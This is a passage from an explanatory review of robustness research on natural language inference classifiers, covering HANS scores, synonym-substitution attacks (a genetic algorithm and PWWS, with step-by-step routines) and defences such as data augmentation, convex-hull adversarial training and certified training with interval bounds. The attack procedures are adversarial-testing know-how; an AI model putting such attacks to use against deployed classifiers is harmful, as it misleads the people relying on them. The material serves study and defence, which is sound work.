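| HANS non-entailments, subsequence | 4.9% | 9.5% | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| HANS non-entailments, constituent | 3.3% | 4.9% | 44.7% | 22.9% |

BERT large matched the estimated human accuracy on the Glockner set. Chien and Kalita credit pretraining on a huge and varied body of text, which supplies knowledge of words that SNLI lacks. Model size made little difference on the Glockner set but a large one on HANS. Even the large models failed on some logical words. BERT large got 0% on premises of the form "A or B" with the hypothesis "A".

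Scores on HANS also vary between studies of the same model. McCoy and colleagues' BERT base got 0% of the subject-object swaps right, while Chien and Kalita's got 72.9%, although both were trained on MultiNLI and scored about 84% on it. Two networks with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly in their use of word order, so a HANS score from a single training run is weak evidence about a model in general.

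*Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test modelled on HANS. It pairs each of 100 premises, such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs", with one hypothesis that follows ("The girl laughs") and one that doesn't ("The dog laughs"). RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 65.5% after training on inference data, while always answering "entailment" would score 50%. Ignatev and colleagues also had an image generator draw each premise and asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, to judge the hypothesis from the picture. This method scored 85.0%. Faulty pictures, such as one in which the dog was laughing too, caused 25 of its 30 errors, and GPT-4o misread a correct picture in the other 5.

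## Synonym attacks and training against them

Synonym attacks test for over-sensitivity by replacing words in the hypothesis with similar ones. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that searches for replacements that change a classifier's answer. Jia and colleagues ran a modified version on the decomposable attention model, whose accuracy on SNLI fell to 40.3%. Training on altered sentences raises accuracy under attack above 70%. However, some permitted substitutes are not true synonyms and can change the correct label.

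### Which words count as synonyms

Ordinary GloVe vectors are a poor source of synonyms, because opposites such as "open" and "close" also have similar vectors. Alzantot and colleagues therefore used counter-fitted vectors, a version of GloVe adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart. A word's neighbours are the eight nearest words in this space, excluding any at a distance of more than 0.5. The attacker uses these vectors only to choose substitutes, and the classifier keeps its own vectors.

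A neighbour may still not fit the sentence. "Head" is a verb in "head for the finish line", and a synonym for the body part would make no sense there. The attacker therefore also uses a language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is. In Jia and colleagues' version, a substitute passes if

log P(text with the substitute) ≥ log P(original text) − 5,

where the text is the word itself and up to six words on either side. If these are natural logarithms, a substitute may make the passage up to e⁵, or about 148, times less probable. The filter therefore removes only the most unlikely wordings.

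On SNLI, both teams let the attacker change the hypothesis but not the premise. Each word can be replaced or left unchanged, so an eight-word hypothesis with eight substitutes for every word would have 9⁸ versions, or about 43 million. Actual numbers are much lower because about half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary have no substitutes. Jia and colleagues give an example from a film review, where the phrase "made one of the best films" has two substitutes for "made", four for "best", three for "films" and none for the other words. That makes 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 versions. The hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line" would have 3⁵ = 243 versions if five of its words had two substitutes each and the rest had none.

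### The genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the classifier and read its label probabilities but knows nothing about its parameters or training data. The attacker chooses a target label and makes one change at a time with the following routine:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its neighbours, eight at most.
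3. Keep the four that the language model rates highest in that position.
4. Try each of the four in the classifier and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, then combines these changes:

1. Apply the routine to the original sentence 60 times to make 60 altered versions.
2. Run the classifier on all of them. If the best version receives the target label, stop.
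3. Otherwise, keep the best version and make 59 new ones. For each, choose two parents, favouring versions that give the target label a high probability. Take each word from one parent or the other at random, then apply the routine to the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 20 generations.

Mixing two parents can combine useful changes. If one parent has replaced "runner" and the other has replaced "head", their child may inherit both replacements.

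The team tested the attack on 500 SNLI pairs that a simple network had classified correctly. This network adds up the word vectors of each sentence and has no attention step. The attack had to flip the network's prediction from entailment to contradiction, or the reverse, by changing at most a quarter of the words in the hypothesis. It succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words on average, or about two words in a nine-word hypothesis.

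In one example, the premise is "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line", and the hypothesis is about a runner heading for the finish line. Replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changed the prediction from entailment, at 86% confidence, to contradiction, at 43%, which was the highest score among the three labels.

On film reviews, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 52% when the attacker applied the routine repeatedly to a single version. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on SNLI to its short sentences, which leave fewer words to change.

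### Probability weighted word saliency

A faster attack decides in advance which words to replace first. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, call their method PWWS. It measures two things for each word i of a text x with the correct label y:

ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with the best substitute for word i)

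Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with word i replaced by an unknown word)

The best substitute is the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most. Sᵢ is the word's saliency, or how much the prediction depends on it. PWWS combines the two into a score:

Hᵢ = ΔPᵢ × exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

The attacker replaces words in descending order of this score and stops when the predicted label changes. Here is an invented example for the hypothesis "Men play football":

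| Word | ΔP | Saliency | Weight from saliency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| men | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.046 |
| play | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| football | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.041 |

The attacker replaces "men" first, although the prediction depends more on "football". Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so they are small, and the softmax turns them into fairly even weights. The order of replacement therefore depends mostly on ΔP.

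PWWS needs about 80 runs of the classifier for an eight-word hypothesis with eight substitutes per word, while the genetic attack can need around 6,000 with Alzantot and colleagues' settings. But PWWS chooses each substitute while the other words are still in their original form, so it can miss substitutes that work only in combination.

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on film reviews, news articles and questions from a website, but not on SNLI. On film reviews, it reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0% by replacing 3.4% of the words. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet and can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another. Swapping names would not suit SNLI, where changing "Mexico" to "Peru" can turn an entailment into a contradiction. When Dong and colleagues later ran PWWS on SNLI, they used Alzantot and colleagues' neighbours instead.

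### Fixing the substitutes in advance

Alzantot and colleagues' attack looks up neighbours for words in the current version of the sentence, so it can replace a word, then replace the replacement, and drift further from the original meaning each time. One change can also allow or rule out changes to the surrounding words. Because the permitted versions depend on the order of the changes, it is hard to define the perturbation set precisely, as a robustness proof requires.

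Jia and colleagues solved both problems by working out the permitted words for every position from the original sentence and allowing only one replacement per position. Their tests also differ from the original ones in other ways:

| | Alzantot and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours depend on | the current altered sentence | the original sentence |
| Words the filter considers on each side | 1 | 6 |
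| Share of hypothesis words that may change | 25% | 100% |
| Generations | up to 20 | 40 |
| Successful result | contradiction instead of entailment, or the reverse | any wrong label |

These differences, along with the different classifiers, mean that the 70% success rate and the 40.3% attack accuracy are not directly comparable.

Giving all synonyms the same vector might be a simpler defence, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. If "men" and "guys" had identical vectors, swapping them could not change the output. But a word's neighbours have neighbours of their own, so guaranteeing the same output for every permitted swap would require giving the same vector to all words connected by a chain of neighbours. Jia and colleagues found that one such chain links 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that used these merged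 vectors could not tell a hypothesis that calls something good from one that calls it bad. Repeatedly replacing words along such a chain can also change a sentence's meaning completely.

Dong and colleagues report that merging synonyms gave 71.3% accuracy on film reviews both with and without an attack. The figures match because the classifier receives the same input for every permitted version of a review. Their own training method, described below, reached 82.5% on unaltered reviews and 79.0% under attack.

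### Training on random substitutions

Data augmentation is the simplest defence that leaves words distinct. For each training pair, Jia and colleagues added four copies with every hypothesis word drawn at random from its permitted set, then trained as usual. During training they permitted all neighbours, without the language model filter, so that the network would learn to resist a wider range of changes than it would face in testing.

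The genetic attack was run on all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. Like the network Alzantot and colleagues attacked, the bag-of-words network in the table adds up the word vectors of each sentence.

| Training | Bag of words, attack accuracy | Decomposable attention, attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.5% | 40.3% |
| Data augmentation | 68.5% | 70.8% |

The two networks are almost equally vulnerable after ordinary training, so the attention step is not the main cause of the errors. Augmentation raised the decomposable attention model's score by about 30 points.

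Augmentation worked much less well on film reviews, where the best augmented network scored only 35.2% under attack. This is probably because reviews are longer than hypotheses. Four random copies can cover a useful share of a hypothesis's versions when there are only 60 or 243, but almost none of the 10³¹ versions of a typical review.

Even on SNLI, training on copies with random synonym swaps may miss the most harmful combinations of words, and the attack used for testing may miss them too. This training raised accuracy under attack to 70.8%, but certified accuracy, the share of examples proven correct under every allowed swap, stayed at 1.4%. Certified training, which minimises a proven upper limit on the loss, narrowed this gap and reached 73.7% accuracy under the same attack.

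### Convex-hull adversarial training

Adversarial training uses input changes that harm the network's predictions, rather than random changes. It has to search for new ones as training updates the network, which Jia and colleagues considered too slow for word substitutions. Alzantot and colleagues report that a successful attack on an SNLI pair took five seconds on average. At that rate, attacking all 549,367 training pairs once would take about a month.

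Finding adversarial examples only once, before retraining, takes less computation but is less reliable. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 such examples to the film-review training data and saw no gain in robustness, although the retrained network classified nearly all the added examples correctly. Ren and colleagues added up to 4,000 examples made with PWWS and found that robustness improved.

Dong and colleagues made the search fast enough to repeat throughout training by using gradients. Since a gradient requires gradual changes and one word cannot change gradually into another, their method blends word vectors. Suppose the word at position i has T permitted versions sᵢ₁, …, sᵢT, including the original, and v(s) is the vector of the word s. The blended vector is

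v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ v(sᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = exp(ŵᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ŵᵢₖ)

The softmax lets the search adjust the numbers ŵᵢⱼ freely without leaving the permitted region. This region contains all blends of the permitted word vectors and is called their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

For example, suppose three permitted words have the vectors (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). These points form a triangle with an area of 1.5. Interval bound propagation uses the smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes, which has an area of 4. The box includes points such as (2, 0) that are not a weighted average of the three vectors. When vectors have hundreds of numbers, the box can contain far more of this unneeded space.

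Most blends do not correspond to any word either. A vector halfway between "men" and "guys" is not something an attacker can type. The method therefore penalises the entropy of the weights,

H(wᵢ) = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ,

which is 0 when one word has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log 9 or about 2.2 for nine words, when they all have equal weight. The complete training objective for a sentence pair x with the label y is

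minimise over the network and its word vectors: max over ŵ of [ −log p(y | x) + 4 × KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̂) ) − 10 × (average of H(wᵢ) over the words) ]

Here x̂ is the pair with blended vectors. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered pair. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the label probabilities for x̂ differ from those for x, and is 0 when they are the same. For each batch of pairs, training takes ten steps to find weights that make the bracketed expression large, then updates the network and its word vectors to make the result smaller. Training the decomposable attention model this way took about 15 hours on one graphics processor.

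Dong and colleagues compared several training methods for the decomposable attention model on SNLI:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.6% | 30.2% | 9.0% |
| Noise of limited size in any direction | 73.5% | 33.1% | 15.4% |
| Substitutes chosen by a gradient estimate | 77.6% | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| Certified training | 77.1% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Convex hull | 76.3% | 74.5% | 72.8% |

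Training with general noise barely helped, which suggests that the altered vectors used in training need to point towards actual substitutes. The gradient estimate, the same kind of approximation that the search for universal triggers uses, worked much better than noise but not as well as the convex hull.

The convex hull method beats certified training by 0.8 points under the genetic attack, which is too small a lead to mean much, and by a clear 4.9 points under PWWS. Unlike certified training, it provides no proof that other attacks would fail.

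After convex-hull training, PWWS lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, from 76.3% to 72.8%. Most of the model's errors under attack are therefore on pairs that it also gets wrong without an attack, and its error rate without an attack is higher than after ordinary training.

Much of the robustness comes from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from convex-hull training, froze them, and trained a new decomposable attention model on them in the ordinary way. It scored 72.1% under the genetic attack, compared with 41.8% for a model with frozen GloVe vectors. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 77.8% compared with 82.6%. The entropy penalty made a smaller difference. Removing it lowered the bag-of-words network's accuracy under the genetic attack from 76.3% to 73.4%.

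### Why the undefended scores differ

Dong and colleagues' model with ordinary training scored 30.2% under the genetic attack, ten points below Jia and colleagues' 40.3%. The two teams used the same substitutes, language model filter, population size and number of generations, so the attack is unlikely to explain the gap.

The most likely cause is the treatment of word vectors. Jia and colleagues kept the GloVe vectors fixed and trained a layer on top of them. Dong and colleagues measured 41.8% with frozen GloVe vectors, which is close to Jia and colleagues' result. Dong and colleagues' 30.2% model presumably adjusted its vectors during training, though they do not say so outright. Training that adjusts the vectors of individual words can separate "men" from "guys" if the two happen to occur with different labels. It also helps a network tell "Mexico" from "Peru", so it can reduce under-sensitivity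 while increasing over-sensitivity.

Other differences between the two studies must also affect the results, at least for the bag-of-words network. It scored 28.8% in Dong and colleagues' main test and 35.8% with frozen vectors, still below the 40.5% that Jia and colleagues measured. One other difference is that Dong and colleagues replaced unknown words with a "NULL" token, while Jia and colleagues deleted them from the decomposable attention model's input.

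The 82.6% clean accuracy listed for ordinary training probably belongs to the frozen-vector model, which has the same clean accuracy. The clean accuracy of the model that scored 30.2% is therefore uncertain.

Accuracy is much lower under PWWS, at 9.0%, partly because Dong and colleagues applied the language model filter to the genetic attack but not to PWWS, so PWWS could use substitutes that the genetic attack could not. When they removed the filter from the genetic attack on a bag-of-words network with convex-hull training, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.8%. They do not report the same comparison for an undefended model, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 30.2% to 9.0% comes from the extra words and how much from a better search.

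### Do the substitutes preserve the label?

All these scores rest on the assumption that the permitted substitutes preserve the label.

Jia and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that human judges in Alzantot and colleagues' study found that the altered texts kept their labels. Those judges read film reviews, not SNLI pairs. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Ren and colleagues carried out a similar check with six Mechanical Turk workers, also without SNLI, and included unaltered texts for comparison:

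| Texts | Human accuracy, original → altered | Classifier accuracy, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 98.0% → 93.0% | 99.0% → 22.0% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 93.0% → 88.0% | 86.0% → 12.0% |
| News articles, convolutional network | 63.9% → 58.0% | 81.0% → 69.0% |

On film reviews, the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 70 points and people's by only five, so changed labels can explain few of the classifiers' errors. On news articles, the classifier's accuracy fell by only twelve points and people's by almost six, so changed or unclear meanings could explain a large part of the classifier's drop.

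Substituting a word is probably more likely to change the correct label in SNLI than in film reviews. A review usually expresses its opinion many times, so one odd word rarely reverses it, but a single word can decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Jia and colleagues' illustration allows "delivered" as a substitute for "made". If the premise is "A woman made a cake", the same sentence as a hypothesis is an entailment, but "A woman delivered a cake" is neutral. The language model filter offers little protection because it only checks whether a sentence is probable, so it can accept a substitution that changes the meaning.

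Jia and colleagues publish more such cases from film reviews altered by their attack, including "till" changed to "unless", "incredible" to "unthinkable", "girls" to "daughters" and "guy" to "buddy". In an SNLI hypothesis, "daughters" could add a family relationship, and "buddy" a friendship, that the premise does not mention.

Alzantot and colleagues' success criterion makes their SNLI result less vulnerable to this objection. A loose synonym may well turn an entailment into a neutral pair but will seldom produce a real contradiction. "A racer wants to head for the finish line" may not strictly follow from the premise about the runner, but the premise doesn't contradict it. Jia and colleagues, however, count any change from the original label as an error, so a model that correctly switched to "neutral" would be marked wrong.

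Changed labels are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The attack lowered the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' frozen-vector model by about 41 points, from 82.6% to 41.8%. Even if half of the new answers were correct, the attack would still have caused genuine errors on about a fifth of the test set. A proper estimate would require people to label altered and unaltered SNLI pairs without knowing which were which, as Ren and colleagues' workers did with reviews and news.

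Faulty substitutes also affect training. If swapping "made" for "delivered" never changes the label in the training data, the network learns to ignore a real difference in meaning. This may account for part of the drop in clean accuracy after robust training. An attack that uses the same substitutes cannot reveal the problem, because the network scores better on it by ignoring the difference. The one-word replacements of Glockner and colleagues would be a better test, since most of them test whether the classifier detects a contradiction created by changing a single word.

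## Proving resistance to synonym changes with interval bounds

A model that withstands an attack may still be vulnerable, because a better search might find a wording that causes an error. Interval bound propagation covers every permitted wording at once by computing a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network, from the word vectors to the label scores. Jia and colleagues applied the method to the decomposable attention model and trained the network to keep these limits close together. For 72.4% of the SNLI test pairs, they could then prove that the network answers correctly whatever combination of permitted synonyms an attacker puts into the hypothesis. After ordinary training, they could prove this for only 1.4%.

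The method came from research on image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel by a small amount. Words are discrete, so Jia and colleagues first had to turn a list of synonyms into ranges of numbers.

### A box around the synonyms

Let φ(w) be the vector of the word w, and S(x, i) the set of permitted words at position i. For each number j in the vector, the limits are

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, taken over all words w in S(x, i).

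Suppose each word vector has only two numbers, and the hypothesis word "men" = (1, 0) has one substitute, "guys" = (2, 1). The first number lies in the range [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1]. These ranges form a box that also contains points such as (1, 1) and (2, 0), which belong to neither word. The extra points make the proof harder but never unsound, because anything proved for every point in the box also holds for the two words.

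The attacker may not change the premise, so each premise word's lower and upper bounds are equal. The calculation handles every version of a hypothesis in a single pass through the network.

### Limits for each operation

An affine operation multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant, z = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + b. It reaches its highest value when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The range of z is [μ − r, μ + r], where

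μ = ½ Σⱼ aⱼ(ℓⱼ + uⱼ) + b and r = ½ Σⱼ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − ℓⱼ).

μ is the output at the centre of the box, and r is the furthest the output can move from μ within the box. For z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and the box around "men" and "guys", μ = 2.5 and r = 2.5, so the range is [0, 5]. The true outputs are 3 for "men" and 2 for "guys".

ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it can be applied to each limit separately:

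[ℓ, u] becomes [max(0, ℓ), max(0, u)].

The range [−2, 3], for instance, becomes [0, 3].

A product of two varying numbers takes its extreme values at the ends of their ranges, so four multiplications are enough:

lower limit = min(ℓ₁ℓ₂, ℓ₁u₂, u₁ℓ₂, u₁u₂) and upper limit = max(ℓ₁ℓ₂, ℓ₁u₂, u₁ℓ₂, u₁u₂).

Multiplying the endpoints of [1, 2] by those of [−1, 3] gives −1, 3, −2 and 6, so the product of the two intervals is [−2, 6]. A dot product is a sum of such products, so its lower limit is the sum of their lower limits, and likewise for the upper limit.

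An attention weight is highest when its own score is at the upper limit and all competing scores are at their lower limits. For the weight of word c, the softmax limits are

upper limit = exp(u_c) / [exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)] and lower limit = exp(ℓ_c) / [exp(ℓ_c) + Σ exp(uⱼ)],

where both sums run over the other words. Suppose F returns its input unchanged and the premise has two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hypothesis word "men" or "guys" then has a score in [1, 2] with the first premise word and in [0, 1] with the second. The first weight is at most e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and at least e¹ / (e¹ + e¹) = 0.50. The second lies in [0.12, 0.50].

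The last step concerns the three label scores. A pair counts as certified if the lower limit of the correct label's score is above the upper limits of the other two. Suppose the correct label is entailment and the ranges are [2, 3] for entailment, [0, 1] for neutral and [−1, 0.5] for contradiction. Entailment then wins by at least 2 to 1. Training requires a number instead of a yes or no, so it uses the highest possible loss for the correct label y:

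u_final = −log { exp(ℓ_y) / [exp(ℓ_y) + Σ exp(u_c)] },

where the sum runs over the two wrong labels. In the example, this is −log [e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰·⁵)], or about 0.46.

The table follows these ranges through the decomposable attention model when only the hypothesis can change.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Premise vectors aᵢ and F(aᵢ) | None, because these values are exact |
| Hypothesis vectors bⱼ and F(bⱼ) | From the substitutes for word j |
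| Score eᵢⱼ | From F(bⱼ) only |
| αⱼ, the average of premise vectors for hypothesis word j | From the weights only |
| βᵢ, the average of hypothesis vectors for premise word i | From both the weights and the vectors |
| Comparison vectors and their sums v₁ and v₂ | From all of the above |

If even one hypothesis word can be replaced, every premise word's comparison has a range of possible values, because βᵢ includes all the hypothesis words. Calculating βᵢ is also the only step here that multiplies two varying numbers. Jia and colleagues simplified this step in their code. Because attention weights are positive and a ReLU makes the word vectors non-negative, each product has a lower bound of ℓ₁ℓ₂ and an upper bound of u₁u₂.

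### Why the limits loosen

The limits contain every true value but are often much too wide, because the calculation treats quantities that move together as if they were independent. In the attention example, "men" has scores of 1 and 0 with the two premise words, and "guys" has scores of 2 and 1. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 1 for both words. Swapping the words therefore leaves the first weight unchanged at 0.73, yet its calculated range is [0.50, 0.88].

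The next step, the weighted average, makes this worse. The two weights must sum to 1, but their upper limits sum to 1.38 and their lower limits to 0.62. If both premise vectors had the value 10 in the same place, their weighted average there would be 10 for either hypothesis word. But the calculated range would be [6.2, 13.8], which the network G would receive as input.

The same problem occurs in layers without attention. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, each in [0, 1], and outputs their sum and their difference. The calculated ranges, [0, 2] and [−1, 1], are exact. A second layer of the same kind outputs 2x₁ and 2x₂, since (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and the difference works out similarly. Each output lies in [0, 2], but the calculated range is [−1, 3], which is twice as wide, because the calculation treats the second layer's inputs as independent when both depend on x₁ and x₂. After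 four such layers, the true ranges have a width of 4 and the calculated ones a width of 16.

The ranges do not always grow this regularly, because real layers have other weights and a ReLU can cut off part of a range. But ordinary training does not penalize wide ranges, so the ranges for the label scores nearly always overlap and the proof fails.

### Training for narrow limits

Certified training includes the worst-case limit in the quantity that training reduces:

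minimise over the network: Σ [ (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × u_final ]

The sum runs over the training pairs, and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst-case loss. Jia and colleagues used a final κ of 0.5 for both of their SNLI networks. If the unaltered pair in the example above has label scores of 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5, its ordinary loss is 0.17, and the combined loss is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.32.

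The bounds are calculated from the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to lower u_final just as it lowers the ordinary loss. This favours networks whose resistance to synonym changes is easy to prove. A robust network with wide bounds is still penalised.

Starting with the full boxes makes training difficult, so Jia and colleagues widened them gradually. They moved each limit towards the original word's value by a factor ε:

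ℓᵢⱼ becomes φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε(φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ) and uᵢⱼ becomes φ(xᵢ)ⱼ + ε(uᵢⱼ − φ(xᵢ)ⱼ).

If the original value is 1 and the full range is [0.4, 2], then ε = 0.25 gives [0.85, 1.25]. At ε = 0 the range is a single point, as in ordinary training. For the decomposable attention model, ε rose evenly from 0 to 1 over the first 50 passes through the training data, while κ rose to its final value. Training then continued with the full ranges, and the team used certified accuracy on the development set to decide when to stop.

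They tested this schedule on film reviews but not on SNLI. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews.

| Network | ε and κ both rise | ε fixed at 1, κ rises | ε rises, κ fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8% | 46.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% |
| Convolutional network | 72.5% | 67.6% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| LSTM | 62.5% | 43.7% | 63.0% | 62.0% |

Widening the boxes gradually helped in every comparison, by 1 to 22 points. When the boxes widened gradually, keeping κ fixed worked slightly better than raising it gradually for all three networks.

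One pass of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary pass. Once the convolutional network was trained, calculating certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

Training can also keep the limits narrow over a long chain of steps. Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which an LSTM had to determine whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After certified training, the LSTM was certified on all 1,000 test sequences. The sequences had at most ten words and the task was very simple, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on ordinary sentences.

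### Word vectors that fit their boxes

The width of the first box depends on how the synonyms' vectors are arranged. Jia and colleagues therefore put a learned layer on top of the fixed GloVe vectors:

φ(w) = ReLU(g(GloVe vector of w)),

where g is an affine operation. They applied it to each word separately and only then drew the box.

To see why the order matters, suppose the GloVe vectors of "men" and "guys" are (1, 0) and (2, 1), and g replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Applying g first gives the vectors (1, 1) and (3, 1). Their box is [1, 3] by [1, 1], a line segment with the two words at its ends. Drawing the box first and applying g to the ranges gives [1, 3] by [0, 2], because the ranges let x₁ and x₂ vary independently even though they rise together.

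On film reviews, the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set without the layer, or with the box drawn before the layer was applied, compared with more than 70% for the full method. Jia and colleagues also measured the average width of each word's box relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary. By this measure, the box was narrower than the one around the original GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words with substitutes after certified training, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

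### Results on SNLI

The table compares ordinary training, data augmentation with random synonym swaps, and certified training on all 9,824 test pairs.

| Training | Bag of words, certified | Bag of words, attack | Decomposable attention, certified | Decomposable attention, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3% | 40.5% | 1.4% | 40.3% |
| Data augmentation | 7.7% | 68.5% | 1.4% | 70.8% |
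| Certified | 72.7% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 73.7% |

After certified training, the true robust accuracy of the decomposable attention model lies between 72.4% and 73.7%, with only about 130 pairs undecided. Accuracy under attack is less than three points higher than after data augmentation, so the main benefit of certified training is knowing how robust the network is.

Certified training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. The bag-of-words network scored 83% after ordinary training and 79% after certified training. Jia and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the decomposable attention model, but Dong and colleagues report 82.6% after ordinary training and 77.1% after certified training.

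On film reviews, the certified convolutional network got only 86% of its training examples right, below the ordinary network's accuracy on test reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Overfitting, in which a network does well on its training data but badly on new data, therefore does not explain the loss of clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

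After certified training, the convolutional network's errors under attack were mostly on reviews where its confidence was already low on the original text. It had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of these errors, compared with 92% of the ordinary network's errors. The genetic attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. Errors that required many simultaneous changes almost disappeared, whereas they persisted with data augmentation.

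A certificate's value depends on the list of synonyms. If the list permits a word that changes the correct label, such as "delivered" for "made", the certificate proves that the network answers the altered sentence wrongly. The 72.4% can therefore include proofs of under-sensitivity as well as robustness, and nobody has reported how many there are of each.

### Why attention gave no advantage

The two networks are practically tied on certified accuracy, with a gap of 0.3 points, or about 30 test pairs. The simpler one is 1.3 points more accurate under attack. This is surprising because comparing words across the sentences should help with this task, and Jia and colleagues offer no explanation.

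Looser bounds at test time are unlikely to explain the difference between the models. The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy is 1.3 points for the decomposable attention model and 2.3 for the bag-of-words network, so the proof misses no more robust pairs with attention than without it. The difference is in clean accuracy. After certified training, Dong and colleagues report 79.4% for the bag-of-words network and 77.1% for the decomposable attention model, although the attention model was 2.5 points ahead after ordinary training.

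Certified training might hurt the decomposable attention model more than the bag-of-words network because of how the two are structured. The bag-of-words network adds up the premise vectors separately, so only its hypothesis sum has a range. In the attention model, both sums have ranges. The easiest way to narrow them may be to make the attention weights respond less to the hypothesis words, which would also make alignment less useful. No study has tested this by comparing the attention weights before and after certified training.

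Another possible cause, which the paper by Jia and colleagues does not mention, is in the code they released. There, F outputs one number per word instead of 200, so each attention score is just the product of two numbers.

This prevents the network from matching particular words with each other. Suppose F gives 1 for "dog" and 2 for "sleeps" in the premise, and 1 for "dog" and 3 for "runs" in the hypothesis. The premise word "dog" then has a score of 1 with "dog" and 3 with "runs", while "sleeps" has scores of 2 and 6. Both premise words score higher with "runs". In general, the hypothesis words have the same order of scores for every premise word, except that the order is reversed when F gives the premise word a negative number. The code also appears to apply the softmax across the wrong sentence, so a premise word's weights on the hypothesis words need not sum to 1.

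If the published experiments used the same code, the network compared each word with a rough summary of the other sentence instead of with its closest counterpart there. That would make it more like the bag-of-words network and would help explain why the two scored within 2.3 points of each other under attack after every kind of training. The certificates would still be valid for the network the team tested, but they would not show whether the 2016 model, with its full alignment step, gains anything from certified training.

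### Certified accuracy and label cues

A certificate proves that the answer is stable, but the network may still have reached it without comparing the two sentences. Classifiers given only the hypothesis label between 67% and 72% of the unaltered test pairs correctly. The certified accuracy that Jia and colleagues report, 72.4%, is barely above that range, though they do not make this comparison.

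The two figures measure different things. A hypothesis-only classifier would also lose accuracy if an attacker replaced words in the hypothesis, and no one has published its certified accuracy. Comparing clean accuracy is fairer. The certified network's 77.1% is 5 points above the best hypothesis-only result, which came from the much larger BERT, and about 10 points above the simple classifier fastText. The ordinary network leads them by roughly 11 and 16 points. The certified network probably still uses the premise, but the part of its accuracy that clearly requires the premise is smaller than the ordinary network's.

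Certified training could push a network to rely on the premise or on hypothesis words that have no permitted substitutes, since the attacker can change neither. Some of those hypothesis words may be label cues. Jia and colleagues noticed a similar problem in film reviews, where words outside the synonym list's vocabulary can never change, which gives the network a strong incentive to base its answers on them. They deleted such words from the reviews but describe no such step for SNLI. Even within the vocabulary, about half of the words have no substitutes.

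Measuring certified accuracy on Gururangan and colleagues' hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, would directly test whether the proven robustness depends on cues in the hypothesis. A result far below 72.4% would mean that much of it does. Jia and colleagues did not publish this figure.

### An attack score below the certified accuracy

Dong and colleagues attacked networks trained with this method using PWWS, the attack that replaces words in order of their estimated effect. The decomposable attention model's accuracy fell to 67.9%. That seems impossible for a network with a certified accuracy of 72.4%. The other networks in the two studies show the same pattern:

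| Network and dataset | Certified accuracy, Jia and colleagues | Accuracy under PWWS, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention, SNLI | 72.4% | 67.9% |
| Bag of words, SNLI | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| LSTM, film reviews | 63.0% | 59.6% |

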